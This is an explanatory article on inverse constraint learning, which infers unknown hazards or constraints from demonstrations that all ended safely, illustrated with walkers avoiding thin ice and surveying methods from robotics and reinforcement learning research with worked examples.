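# Learning where dangers lie from how others avoid them

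## Learning dangers from safe behaviour alone

People often learn where a danger lies by noticing that others avoid it. Researchers in robotics and machine learning study a strict version of this, in which every example the learner sees ended without harm and nobody tells the learner which places or actions are dangerous. The learner may be a person, an animal or a computer program.

Suppose a newcomer to a lakeside town in winter watches people walk across the ice each morning from the jetty to some fishing huts. They all walk around the same patch, although the direct route runs through it. The patch looks like the rest of the lake, nobody falls in, and nobody explains the detour. What can the newcomer know about the patch if no one ever steps on it?

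Ice hides the currents and underground springs that thin it in spots, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR) notice *DNR Urges Caution On Early Ice Covers* (2025), so inspecting the surface is not enough to tell whether it is safe. The department does not monitor the ice itself and refers people to local fishing clubs, outfitters and bait shops, so locals plausibly know something that the surface does not show. Michigan DNR's *DNR urges safety on, around the ice* (2025) also suggests asking locals, but warns visitors not to "rely on what you see others doing". Pressure cracks can open within hours, so yesterday's footprints do not show that the ice is safe today.

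### The lake as a decision problem

We can divide the ice into squares. The *state* is the square the walker is on, and an *action* is a step to a neighbouring square. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next step from each square, or the probability of each possible step. A walker who follows a policy from the jetty to the huts produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of squares and steps, which is roughly what footprints in the snow would show. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the walk serves its purpose, ignoring safety. For example, if each step scores −1, shorter walks score higher. The squares, steps and rewards, together with a description of where each step leads, including slips, form a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trying to increase its reward.

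A *constraint* is a rule that forbids certain states or actions whatever reward they bring, such as "keep off the patch". The *cost* expresses the rule as a number, here 1 for every step onto the patch and 0 for every other step. With a cost and a limit on it, the lake becomes a constrained Markov decision process, a model that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The best policy in it will

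maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

where r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s, Σ adds them up over the walk, E averages over chance, and d is the limit. (Most published versions also give later steps less weight.) If d is zero and costs are never negative, the walker may never touch the patch, and the constraint is hard. If d is above zero the constraint is soft, and it tolerates an occasional entry as long as the average stays under the limit. Thin ice calls for the hard kind.

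A constraint differs from a large negative reward, even though both can produce the same footprints. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) show this in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an example of two routes, which also applies to the lake. Suppose the straight walk scores 10, the detour scores 9, and everyone takes the detour. Either a ban on crossing the patch or a penalty of 1.5 for crossing it, which lowers the straight walk to 8.5, would explain this. If fresh snow then lowers the detour's score to 8, a walker under the ban still goes round, but one under the penalty goes straight across, since 8.5 beats 8. If the ban is real, someone who had learned the penalty from the footprints would predict every walk correctly until the snow fell, then wrongly expect walkers to cross the patch.

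The newcomer has watched many walks and knows the squares, the possible steps and roughly what the walk is for, but does not know c. The people who walk are the *demonstrators*, and their recorded walks are the *demonstrations*. Trying to recover c from demonstrations that obey it is called inverse constraint learning, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume that the learner can observe rewards but not costs. They note that such a learner can be too cautious if it stays close to the demonstrations, but may take unsafe steps if it pursues higher reward.

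### Four links between a hazard and a conclusion

The newcomer's inference depends on four conditions: there is a hazard, the demonstrator knows of it or at least believes in it, this belief changes where the demonstrator walks, and the newcomer interprets the change correctly. If one of these conditions fails, the newcomer may not be able to tell from the shore.

People may avoid a place that holds no danger, or no longer does, only because others avoid it. Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson of Karolinska Institutet in Sweden produced a similar habit in the laboratory. They asked volunteers to choose between two pictures 20 times and warned them that a wrong choice would bring an electric shock, though no choice ever did. Before choosing, the volunteers watched a film of another person who always picked picture A, but the film did not show the outcome. They copied that choice more than 95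 per cent of the time, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015), compared with 60 per cent when they had a chance of winning cinema tickets instead of the threat of a shock. In a further experiment, each new group watched choices from the group before it, and after five such generations picture A still made up 95 per cent of the answers. Lindström and Olsson's paper, *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015), adds a simulation in which copying, together with the satisfaction of having avoided a punishment, sustains traditions even where punishment never comes.

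Copying a choice of picture takes no effort, whereas the walkers' detour takes extra time every morning, so someone on the lake might check sooner whether it is necessary. But people did copy most under threat, and if nineteen of twenty walkers are copying the twentieth, their trails together are little better evidence of danger than one trail.

The demonstrator may also be wrong about a real hazard. A walker who has never heard of the spring may cross above it unharmed, and a learner who sees the footprints then counts the thin ice as safe. Demonstrators can also make subtler mistakes about how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people whose actions would be close to ideal if their beliefs about the world were correct, such as a driver who skids because he misjudges how the car will handle on ice. In simulation, a standard algorithm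 that assumes the person's beliefs are correct inferred the wrong goals from such behaviour. It did better when given an estimate of those beliefs. Several sets of beliefs tend to fit the same actions equally well, though, so Reddy and colleagues narrow the choice by using behaviour from several tasks or by assuming that the person is not too far off. They studied how to infer goals, but a newcomer trying to learn about hazards from a confident, mistaken fisherman has the same problem.

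A correct belief about a danger can also leave behaviour unchanged. A fisherman who knows where the spring is may take the same route he would have taken without knowing, because his hut is at the other end of the lake. His neighbour also knows about the spring but crosses there anyway because he is late.

The learner must still work out why people avoid something. They may go round a patch of ice to keep out of the wind or to greet a friend. Liu and colleagues point out that various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why inverse constraint learning usually takes the reward as given. The learner may also see too little of the situation. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, report that doctors give different doses of a blood-pressure drug to patients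 in the same present condition because their histories differ. A program that sees only the present condition cannot tell which doses the doctors were avoiding, or for which patients.

### Four kinds of state

Even if every link holds, the footprints are much more informative about some squares than others. We can sort the squares by what the walkers did and what they stood to gain.

- *Visited* squares have footprints on them. They were safe, at least for someone of that weight on that day.
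- Squares *skipped at a price* lie where crossing would have shortened somebody's walk, and still nobody crossed.
- Squares *skipped for free* lie off every sensible route. Nobody on the way to the huts has a reason to enter the north bay.
- *Unreachable* squares are ones that no walker could get to from the jetty, thin ice or not, such as those beyond a channel of open water.

Skipped squares give positive evidence of danger only when the demonstrators gave up reward by skipping them, which a constraint would explain. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) formally divide state-action pairs in nearly the same way. They call a pair expert-consistent if the demonstrator takes that action, constraint-violating if the demonstrator never takes it although it would bring more reward, and non-critical if the demonstrator never takes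 it and it would bring no more reward. They leave out states in which every action breaks the constraint, because a demonstrator who obeys the constraint has no policy there for the learner to explain.

A state labelled "non-critical" may still be dangerous. Yue and colleagues look for the smallest set of prohibitions that accounts for the demonstrator's behaviour, so they do not forbid a state unless the behaviour requires it. Liu and colleagues draw a small grid in which forbidding any of three regions is consistent with the same demonstrated path. Only the middle region forced the demonstrator to take extra steps, so a learner that prefers the smallest explanation forbids only that one. A learner can instead forbid every state that no demonstration visited, which Liu and colleagues call a trivial solution. On the lake, this learner is the newcomer who steps only in existing footprints,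 and so stays dry but never gets anywhere new. Both learners avoid the patch, but they disagree about the north bay. More walks to the same huts will not settle this, though a walk to a new hut on the bay's far shore might.

Suppose a second route to the huts is exactly as short as the usual one, but nobody ever takes it. Yue and colleagues treat such a route as forbidden in their informal discussion, but their formal definition classes an action that brings no extra reward as non-critical. Which reading is right depends on how the walkers choose. The lack of prints suggests the route is forbidden if they choose at random among equal routes, since they would sooner or later have used both, but not if they keep to one route out of habit.

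### Avoidance compared with observed harm

If the newcomer had watched somebody fall through, most of the chain would be unnecessary, because an accident reveals the hazard whatever the victim believed or wanted. *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* describes a laboratory version of this. Participants watch a film in which one signal comes before something unpleasant for the demonstrator and another does not, and they learn which signal to fear without suffering anything themselves. Lindström and Olsson's volunteers saw the choice but never the consequence, so avoidance was their only evidence.

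Labels can serve a similar purpose. If the owner of the bait shop marks the patch on a map, the newcomer knows those squares are dangerous without needing footprints. Some methods for safe exploration depend on labels for individual states. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, require only whole trajectories that were safe, and infer danger from the higher-reward trajectories that the demonstrator did not take.

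The easiest case to overlook is a dataset of expert behaviour that includes accidents, such as hospital records. Fang and colleagues infer constraints from records of past treatment in which some patients died, and they evaluate their method on equal numbers of survivors and deaths. A learner with such records can in principle compare treatments that ended well with those that ended badly. Safe-only data does not allow this comparison, because no trajectory enters a hazard and no state is labelled dangerous.

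A learner might have to do without examples of bad outcomes because nobody can collect them. In driving, they are also very rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so uncommon that most driving data contain very little information about them. In safety-critical perception tasks, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one. As driving improves, there are even fewer such events to learn from.

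In medicine, learning by trial and error is ethically problematic because the program would be experimenting on patients. Fang and colleagues examined how a reinforcement learning program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, dosed vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute are associated with higher mortality. Doctors exceeded that level in 2.27 per cent of cases and the program in 7.44 per cent. Sudden changes of more than 0.75 between two time points made up 2.45 per cent of the doctors' decisions and 21 per cent of the program's. A fixed cap would ignore how much patients differ in the doses they tolerate, so Fang and colleagues try to infer the limits from what doctors did. However, the doctors' own high doses show that experts do not always stay within a limit set by others.

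In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a robot cannot learn the torque limit of its joints by exceeding it, because doing so even once can cause irreversible damage. Learning from a fixed dataset with no further trials, called offline reinforcement learning, avoids this problem only if the dataset was collected safely, and often it was not. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, note that the main earlier offline method needs a second dataset from policies that may have broken the constraint. In the simulated-robot benchmark they use, 50,000 steps come from demonstrators who obeyed the constraint and 200,000 from these other policies. Zhang and colleagues gave their own constraint learner only the demonstrators' 50,000 steps.

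## How a detour reveals a danger

A learner that has only safe demonstrations can still construct examples of danger from the higher-reward routes that the demonstrators did not take. Chou and colleagues built their 2018 method on this idea, and Zhang and colleagues rely on it too.

On the lake, the argument goes like this:

1. The walker takes the best route that the constraints allow, or nearly the best.
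2. The newcomer knows the reward. Here, a shorter walk is a better one.
3. The newcomer knows how movement works: where each step leads, which steps a walker can make, and where the walk has to begin and end.
4. As far as the newcomer can tell, a shorter route than the walker's was possible.
5. If that route were allowed, the walker would have taken it. It must therefore break a constraint that the newcomer does not know about.

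The *forgone reward* is the reward the walker gave up by taking the detour. Even a long detour suggests only that some square on the avoided route is dangerous, without showing which one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the argument also works when the learner replaces only a few consecutive steps of a walk. A replacement can look good at first but leave the walker somewhere worse, so they add the best reward still obtainable from where it ends. If the total exceeds the demonstrator's, the new steps must break the constraint. Otherwise the demonstrator could have taken them, continued in the best permitted way, and done better than a route assumed to be the best.

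### From untaken routes to unsafe squares

Chou and colleagues turn this into a puzzle for a computer. They divide the space into cells and give each cell z an unknown u(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every route then adds a condition:

Σ u(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstrated route

Σ u(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each better route that nobody took

This is an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can search for an assignment that meets all the conditions. Usually there are several. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, Chou and colleagues take each cell that no demonstrator has visited, declare it safe, and run the solver again. If the solver finds no solution, the cell is unsafe in every assignment that fits the demonstrations. They can also use the solver to find the single most plausible assignment,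 for instance one in which unsafe cells cluster together. In their tests this came closer to the true hazard, but the cells it marks as unsafe are not guaranteed to be so.

A computer can list every shorter route on a small grid, but a car has infinitely many, so Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run. The method treats an entire trajectory, with all its positions and steering commands, as one point in a space of many dimensions. It starts from a trajectory that improves on the demonstration and obeys the known rules, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the set of such trajectories, and repeats. With enough repetitions, the samples cover the set evenly.

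A long untaken route gives little information about which cells are unsafe. If a route has seven cells and its two ends are known to be safe, at least one of the five in between must be unsafe, but it could be any of them. This rules out only the possible unsafe sets that contain none of the five, which are 1 in 32 of the total. A route with only one cell not known to be safe rules out half of the possible sets, because that cell must be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch of it, as does the follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019).

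### A grid of 25 cells

Chou and colleagues use a 5×5 grid to measure how much information the untaken routes add. The demonstrator can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, wants the shortest path, and must avoid a U-shaped region unknown to the learner. Each cell may be safe or unsafe, so at the start there are 2^25 possible unsafe sets. They count how many of these sets remain possible after each of four demonstrations.

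| Demonstrations seen | Sets left, using visited cells only | Sets left, also using shorter untaken routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column uses only the footprints. The first demonstration crosses seven cells, which leaves 18 undecided and 2^18 possible sets. After the fourth, eight cells still have no footprints. Each could be safe or unsafe, so 2^8 = 256 sets remain. Considering the shorter routes that nobody took reduces this number to three.

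The third and fourth demonstrations each divide both columns by exactly four. Each shows that two new cells are safe but adds no information about where the danger is. The learner had already learned all it could from detours after the first two walks.

All three remaining sets include six of the eight unvisited cells. They differ on the last two, with one set including only the first, another only the second, and the third both. Both cells belong to the U, but no further demonstration can establish this, wherever it starts and ends. Any shorter route that enters one of them also enters the other or some other unsafe cell, so the learner can always explain why nobody took that route without assuming that this particular cell is unsafe. A demonstrator who cared about something besides distance might have had a reason to cross just one of them. Chou and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning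 can establish danger only in the outer shell of a hazard, and in the grid it does not establish danger in every cell of that shell.

### Demonstrators who usually choose well

The integer program treats an untaken shorter route as proof. Real people sometimes take a worse route for no reason, and then one odd walk can put a hazard where there is none. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace proof with probability. They assume that people take better routes more often:

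P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

R is the total reward of the route, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed routes, so that the probabilities add up to one. For N independent walks, the likelihood is the product of their exp(R) values divided by Z^N. If no demonstrator used a cell, forbidding it leaves the numerator unchanged but removes routes from Z, which raises the likelihood. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that rules out the routes with the most total probability without ruling out any demonstration.

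Suppose four routes lead to the huts:

| Route | Reward | Chance if all routes are allowed | Chance if X is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | −2 | 78.7% | 0 |
| First detour | −4 | 10.6% | 49.9% |
| Second detour | −4 | 10.6% | 49.9% |
| Through Y | −10 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Five people walk to the huts, and each uses one of the two detours. If all four routes were allowed, this would happen about once in 2,300 times. Forbidding X reduces Z from 0.1720 to 0.0367, a factor of 4.69, so it multiplies the likelihood of the five walks by 4.69^5, or about 2,270. Forbidding Y as well multiplies it by only another 1.006. Hardly anyone would go through Y even if it were allowed, so the lack of footprints there is almost no evidence of danger, even if the ice at Y is much thinner than at X.

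If four of the five merely copied the first, the factor shrinks from 2,270 to 4.69.

If the learner may forbid any combination of cells, the trivial solution of forbidding every unvisited cell always scores best. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that this greedy method removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best combination of the same size. The method stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed routes by less than a threshold they set at 0.1.

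In their model, the improvement from forbidding a cell is −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of walks expected to go through it. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner forbids a cell if more than about 9.5 per cent of walks were expected to go through it and none did. X easily meets this condition, at 79 per cent, and Y does not come close.

This rule does not account for how many walks the learner has seen. If one walker in ten crosses a harmless cell, there is a 59 per cent chance that nobody crosses it in five walks, which would lead the learner to forbid it wrongly. After a hundred walks the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Scobee and Sastry saw the same tendency when they simulated walks on a 9×9 grid. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. One real constraint, a ban on diagonal steps up and to the left, went undetected even with 100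 demonstrations because the goal lay to the right and walkers had no reason to step that way.

They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to a fixed goal. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, because the squares it had already forbidden made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also forbade three empty squares. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but risked forbidding more empty squares.

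Scobee and Sastry inferred the reward for this experiment from how people walked through the same space before the obstacle was there. To have this large advantage, the newcomer at the lake would need footprints from before the ice thinned.

### If the learner has the wrong reward

Suppose the ice at X is safe, but people dislike the cold wind there so much that the route through X is worth −5 to them. About 84 per cent of walkers would then avoid X anyway, so five detours favour a ban on X by a factor of only 2.3. A newcomer who has not noticed the wind still scores the route at −2 and still calculates a factor of 2,270, and so mistakes people's dislike of the wind for evidence of a hazard.

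Knowing about the wind does not fully solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner would forbid X even with the correct reward, because it expected 16 per cent of walkers to cross there and none did. More walks would help, because one crossing is enough to clear X and the chance that twenty walkers in a row all avoid it is about 3 per cent. But if people disliked the wind enough to score the route at −10, only about one walker in 800 would cross, and the newcomer could watch for years without knowing whether people were avoiding wind or thin ice.

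The learner does not need to know the reward exactly, though. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, give the learner a range of possible rewards and ask which places are unsafe under all of them. In one test, the reward had two unknown weights that could be positive or negative. Someone with a negative weight enjoys a longer path and might make the same detours with no obstacle in the way, so the learner could not establish that any place was unsafe. In another test with the same demonstrations, the reward had twenty unknown weights, all of which penalised length, and the learner recovered the whole obstacle.

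So whether the learner can rule out other motives for the detour matters more than how many details of the reward are missing. Ruling them out is often easy for a robot. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) assumes a known reward because many robots are meant only to take the shortest path or the least time. It can be harder for people walking across a lake, who may take a detour for exercise, a view or company.

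Watching people who want different things can reduce the problem. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop the usual assumption that all demonstrators have the same objective, and infer their shared constraints together with their individual preferences. If skiers, dog walkers and a man late for work all go round X, a private dislike becomes a less likely explanation, though they could still be avoiding something nearly everybody dislikes, such as a cold wind.

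The learner could also learn the reward from data, but errors in the learned reward carry over to the constraint. Zhang and colleagues tried this with five simulated robots. One was a four-legged robot with a limit on how fast certain joints could turn. It broke the limit on about 15 of every 1,000 steps when the constraint learner had used the exact reward, and on about 89 when it had used a neural network's approximation. Violations also rose for the other four robots. This is partly because the method depends on the reward's slopes, meaning how the reward changes with small movements, and an approximation can get the values nearly right but the slopes wrong. Training the approximation on the true slopes as well reduced violations for all five robots, but someone who has the true slopes has little need to learn the reward.

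### If the demonstrators are careless

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method allows for imperfect demonstrators by bounding how imperfect they are. Suppose a walker's route is never more than a fraction δ longer than the shortest permitted one. If the walk has length L, the shortest permitted route must be at least L/(1 + δ) long, so any route shorter than that is forbidden. Routes with lengths between L/(1 + δ) and L could be safe ones that the walker missed, so the learner has to ignore them.

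Allowing for imperfect walkers can make real dangers harder to detect. Suppose a detour takes 11 minutes and the direct route takes 10. If walkers always choose the fastest open route, the detour shows that the direct route is closed. But if their routes can take up to 10 per cent longer than the fastest, the detour rules out only open routes shorter than 11/1.1 = 10 minutes. The direct route takes exactly 10, so it could be open. A detour shows that a route is closed only when it is longer by a greater percentage than the allowance for carelessness. Hazards that are easy to avoid, such as a small hole that people pass with two extra steps, are therefore the first to go undetected.

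The loss is more gradual in the probabilistic version. Scobee and Sastry's full formula multiplies R by a number β that describes how consistently people choose the better route. The four-route example used β = 1. With β = 0.5, the five detours favour a ban on X by a factor of about 68 instead of 2,270. With β = 0, people choose at random, and the factor is 4.2.

Chou and colleagues used a compromise in an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any route that scored more than 10 per cent better than the driver's as certainly unsafe. For smaller improvements, the assumed probability of danger fell steadily to zero, so a route 5 per cent better counted as unsafe with probability 0.5. The learned map had the largest error of all their experiments. They had expected this because some of the labels are bound to be wrong.

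A demonstrator can also be stuck in a habit that no small change would improve. Someone who always passes to the left of the patch may have perfected that route without finding out that passing on the right is shorter. Chou and colleagues (2020) cover such cases by comparing each demonstration only with slight variations of itself. They prove that this can never establish more danger than comparison with every possible route would, if the learner could list them all, and sometimes it establishes much less. In one of their examples, an obstacle as thin as a line, just touching the middle of each path, would explain the demonstrations as well as the real box did, so the learner could not be certain that an area of any size was unsafe.

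A learner that makes no allowance for people's mistakes will tend to infer false reasons for them. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes this as a likely outcome for its own method, which, given poor demonstrations, would find other constraints under which they look optimal.

Carelessness can also cause the opposite mistake, missing a real danger. In the integer program and in Scobee and Sastry's method, constraints must allow every demonstration. If a hundred people go round X and then one person in a hurry runs across and is lucky, neither method can forbid X. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the requirement in future work.

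In *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar infer a probability for each possible constraint instead of choosing one. They report that their method can learn from imperfect demonstrations and from fragments of a walk. Using probabilities also makes it harder to overrate a large factor. If the newcomer initially believed that one square in a thousand was dangerous, five detours with a combined factor of 2,270 would raise the probability that X is dangerous to 69 per cent. A factor of 2.3 would raise it only to about 0.2 per cent.

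### If the learner misjudges what was possible

A detour is evidence of danger only if the demonstrator could have taken the better route. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with people who are good at a task but have to control a robot through a limited interface, such as a joystick with separate modes. If the joystick could move the arm along only one axis at a time, the operator would have to move it seven units to get it three across and four up, although the straight line is five. A learner that assumed the arm could move freely would conclude that the operator moved it two extra units to avoid something on the diagonal.

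The reverse error is less harmful. A learner that models movement as more restricted than it is will miss some alternative routes and find fewer hazards. It will also find fewer hazards when movement really is restricted, because a driver with only one way to get from start to goal cannot reveal a hazard by taking a detour.

Chou and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the rules of movement. Zhang and colleagues have it learn them from the safe demonstrations. This is riskier, because the better routes it constructs lead away from the only places where it has seen how the robot moves. They checked these routes against the true constraints, which they had hidden from the learner. For the five simulated robots, between 92 and 100 per cent of the routes the learner picked out as better broke the constraint somewhere. That is a good result for learned rules of movement, but the demonstrators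 were near-optimal programs and the reward was exact, so the experiments did little to test the method's other premises.

The alternatives also have to be long enough to reach the danger. One of the robots had to stay on one side of a line. None of its higher-reward alternatives crossed the line on the first step, but 83 per cent were across it by the twenty-fourth. A learner that looked only one step ahead would have labelled harmless positions as dangerous and missed the dangerous ones beyond the line.

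On ice, unlike in these simulations, a step may not lead where the walker intended. Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when steps go as intended, and they point out in an appendix that chance also affects which walks become demonstrations. Suppose that a step beside the hole ends in the water three times in ten, and that only people who reach the huts leave a complete trail. The newcomer then sees only the seven steps in ten that were harmless, and both methods require the learner to count the step as safe.

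## Training a danger detector from safe demonstrations

Marking cells on a map works for a lake, but not for a robot whose state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds. Most current methods for such robots train a neural network that takes a state and returns a cost. To train it they need examples of dangerous states as well as safe ones, and the demonstrations contain only safe ones. The usual solution is a loop that produces the missing examples:

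1. Guess a constraint. The first guess can be that nothing is forbidden.
2. Train a policy that earns as much reward as the guess allows.
3. Compare where this policy goes with where the demonstrators went.
4. Raise the cost of places that only the policy visits.
5. Return to step 2 with the new guess.

On the lake, the first policy goes straight through the patch. No demonstrator did, so the method rates the middle of the patch as highly dangerous. The second policy cuts across a corner, so the method rates the corner as highly dangerous too. The loop ends when no allowed route is better than the detour. It uses the same evidence as Chou and colleagues' sampling of shorter routes, but it looks for the best untaken route in each round instead of trying to cover them all. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* applies the loop to limits that need to hold only on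 average, and adjusts the constraint until the program behaves like the demonstrator.

### The loop as a game

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the loop as a game between two players. One picks a policy π and the other picks a constraint c from a set of candidates. Write J(π, f) for the average total of f that a policy collects over an episode, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. The constraint player tries to maximise

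J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

which is the extra cost the policy incurs compared with the demonstrator. A constraint scores well here if it is expensive for the policy and cheap for the demonstrator. The policy player tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the extra cost at zero or below.

To do that, the policy player gives cost a penalty weight λ and maximises r − λc. The weight starts at zero and rises while the policy's cost is over the limit. In the earlier walking example, going straight across scores 10 and the detour scores 9, but crossing the patch has a cost of 1. The best policy therefore crosses the patch until λ passes 1, then takes the detour. The limit is the demonstrator's cost under the current guess, so the demonstrator's own behaviour is always allowed.

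A constraint player that responded only to the latest policy could keep cycling through the same constraints. It might forbid a shortcut on the left, then drop that ban to forbid one on the right when the next policy uses it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose each new constraint against all the earlier policies together. Over many rounds, these constraints do nearly as well on average as the best single constraint picked in hindsight, with a shortfall of ε per time step.

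Their central theorem states that, for episodes of T steps, at least one constraint in the sequence produces a policy π with

J(π, c\*) − J(π_E, c\*) ≤ εT and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

where c\* is the true constraint. The policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and it breaks the true constraint by at most εT more, an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The reward half holds because the demonstrator's policy is allowed under every guessed constraint, so the best allowed policy gets at least as much reward. For the safety half, each policy obeyed the constraint it was trained under, so its extra cost under that constraint was zero or less. Even the best single constraint in hindsight would have given the policies an average extra cost only εT higher. The true constraint is one of the candidates, so the policies' average extra cost under it is at most εT, and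 at least one policy is at or below that average.

This argument doesn't require the learner to find c\*. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only where the demonstrator never goes, the learner has no clear way to choose between them. They call recovering the true constraint a "red herring" on realistic problems, because a constraint only has to forbid the dangerous places where a policy would have reason to go. A newcomer bound for the huts can walk safely without knowing about the north bay. But the theorem covers only the task in the demonstrations, and a new destination could give the policy a reason to enter the bay.

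The less ambitious goal also makes the method less dependent on skilled demonstrators. The integer program needs near-optimal demonstrators, because otherwise a detour may not indicate a danger. In this method, a safe but inefficient demonstrator just sets a low standard for reward.

The theorem still makes strong assumptions: the set of candidates includes the true constraint, the policy player finds the best allowed policy each time, and there are enough demonstrations to measure the demonstrator's average cost. It guarantees that one of the constraints is good enough but doesn't identify which, so Kim and colleagues pick one using validation data.

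### Learning a speed limit and a boundary

Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which earns reward by moving forward. In one task it had to keep its speed at or below 0.75, and in another it had to stay on one side of a slanted line. The demonstrators were programs trained with the true limit, and the learner received 20 of their trajectories.

After the first round, the learned speed limit was off by 0.249 and the boundary by 0.052. After ten rounds, the errors were 0.006 and 0.000. The resulting policies got more reward than the demonstrators in both tasks. The policy broke the true constraint less than the demonstrator did in the boundary task, but slightly more in the speed task.

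The learner only had to find each limit, though, because it was given the information that the first constraint depended on speed alone and the second on position alone, and that both were linear. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The learner no longer recovered the limits exactly, but its policies still earned more reward than the noisy demonstrators and were just as safe.

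Kim and colleagues also compared their method with an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' approach, which searches for better trajectories once and then fits a single constraint. Its errors were 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the boundary. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because Kim and colleagues had to replace its hit-and-run sampling, which cannot cover trajectories of a thousand steps in about 30 dimensions. But the speed error is almost the same as that of their own method after one round, which suggests that most of the later improvement came from repeating the loop.

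The loop can also forbid far too much. Many training methods reward a policy for some randomness, so the policy occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding everything the demonstrator did not visit, which is the trivial solution again. Kim and colleagues counter this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint.

### Where the bad examples come from

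Policies in the early rounds enter the hazard because nothing forbids it yet. The loop learns from those visits and needs many of them. Going by Kim and colleagues' settings, a full run takes about 4 million steps for the speed limit and 10 million for the boundary.

Running these trials in a simulator does no harm, and the simulator has to model only movement accurately, not the hazard. Similarly, the newcomer can trace routes on a map of the lake without knowing where the ice is thin. But if nobody can simulate a machine well enough, the learner has to run its trials in the real world, where it causes the accidents it was supposed to avoid.

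*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) presents ICSDICE, a method that needs no new trials. It searches recorded data for patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the demonstrator's, called superior distributions, and infers the constraint from them. This is why it needs the second dataset mentioned earlier.

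That dataset can contain many violations. In the benchmark of five simulated robots that Zhang and colleagues adopted from Quan and colleagues, between 23 and 74 per cent of the steps in the dataset break the constraint, depending on the robot. None of these steps is labelled as dangerous, but the data is still very far from safe-only. Collecting similar data in the lake example would require people to walk across the thin ice hundreds of times.

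### Imagined violations

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual KKT, replaces both the trials and the second dataset with predictions:

1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the actions. Do this 64 times.
3. Predict where each altered sequence leads, and do the same for the original actions.
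4. Add up the predicted reward of each sequence, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after its last step.
5. Keep the altered sequences that score higher than the original.
6. Train a second network, the constraint, to give positive values on the sequences kept and values of zero or less on the demonstrations. A positive value means "unsafe".

No robot carries out the altered actions. The original actions go through the same prediction network, so both sequences start from the same state and differ only in the actions that follow.

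A lemma justifies the fifth step. It puts the earlier argument about replacing a few steps of a walk into a formula. For a sequence of H steps with states x and actions u, define the score

Σ γ^h r(x_h, u_h) + γ^H V\*(x_H), summed from h = 0 to H − 1

Here γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and V\* is the most reward obtainable from the final state without breaking the constraint. A sequence that outscores the best permitted trajectory must break the constraint at least once in its H steps.

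The proof must also cover dead ends, where no step has broken the constraint yet but there is no permitted way to continue. V\* is then minus infinity, so the sequence cannot have the higher score.

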